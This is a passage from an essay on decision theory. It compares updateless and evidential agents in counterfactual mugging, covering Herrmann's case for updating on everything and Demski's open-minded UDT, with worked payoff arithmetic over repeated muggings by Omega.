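Wyeth acknowledges that if his evidential agent is free to modify itself from the moment of its creation, it may start making commitments when it knows almost nothing, and so end up bound by a bad early prior after all. He hopes this is less of a danger with mathematics, because the agent may need to do a good deal of it before it sees any reason to commit. I am less hopeful, because working out the case for committing in counterfactual mugging takes only two multiplications and a sum.

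### Updating on everything, or only on the prior

Daniel Herrmann would give up talk of counterfactuals entirely and have agents update on everything, which leaves none of the empirical part. The agent refuses to pay Omega when the coin lands heads, just as it does when the digit is even. A considerable advantage is that it never has to decide whether a calculator's reading is an observation or how early the beliefs it uses should be.

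The drawback is that the agent would accept the engineer's wiring before either kind of mugging. Philosophers who study choice over time have a partial defence, called sophisticated choice. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will later do and plans around it. It knows that it will refuse Omega, so it never plans to pay and then abandons the plan. In that sense it is consistent, but it still prefers to become a different kind of agent whenever somebody offers. Anyone who takes Herrmann's side has to say that this preference is not a defect, and that an agent which accepts a useful commitment when offered one is choosing well.

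Demski's open-minded version of UDT keeps more. He imagines someone who knows exactly what to value and wants to build a UDT agent, but can't tell which of two priors, P₁ or P₂, represents their own beliefs. The agent will be clever enough to find out. If P₁ is right, and P₂ is so bad that an agent giving both equal weight forever would cause a catastrophe, the builder would want the agent to update on which prior is correct, even if it stays updateless about other things. Demski thinks we are all in this position, because none of us knows exactly which prior we would endorse.

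For a single coin, the proposal gives a fairly clear answer. The agent still pays after seeing heads, because that result doesn't show that even odds were the wrong prior for the toss. If it discovers that the coin has two heads, it revises its prior and refuses. The answer is less clear for the digit. Once the agent has calculated that the digit is even, it could conclude that even odds had been right for an agent that knew so little, or that the correct prior had assigned probability 1 to an even digit all along.

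Demski suggests counting a coin toss as fair if he can see it as part of a sequence in which heads and tails come up about equally often, with no other pattern that his limited intelligence could exploit. By this standard, a distant digit of pi is a fair coin to an agent only until the agent can calculate it. An open-minded agent that adopted the standard would keep paying over coins but stop paying over digits once it could calculate them. It would end up close to an agent with only the empirical part, and would be open to the same offer at nine in the morning.

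Even with coins, the agent might not always pay. Demski also tries treating the two branches as parties to a bargain. Suppose that the agent has $500 and that Omega's weekly mugging over a single toss, for $100 against $10,000, stops after five visits. If the agent maximizes the product of what it would end up with in the two branches, it pays twice, because $300 × $20,500 is slightly more than the $200 × $30,500 it would get by paying three times. If it maximized expected value under the prior, it would pay all five times.

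Soto objected that somebody could punish the agent even for updating on which prior it endorses. Demski was willing to assume such punishments away to get clean results, as long as the theory also handled them tolerably well. He thought an agent could get some of the benefit of each approach by paying on some visits and not on others. But nobody has proved that an open-minded agent would keep its own procedure, and the five visits suggest why that may be hard. Before the toss, paying every time has an ordinary expected value of $24,750 and paying twice has one of $9,900, so an agent that still used expected value at that point would want to bind itself to pay on every visit.
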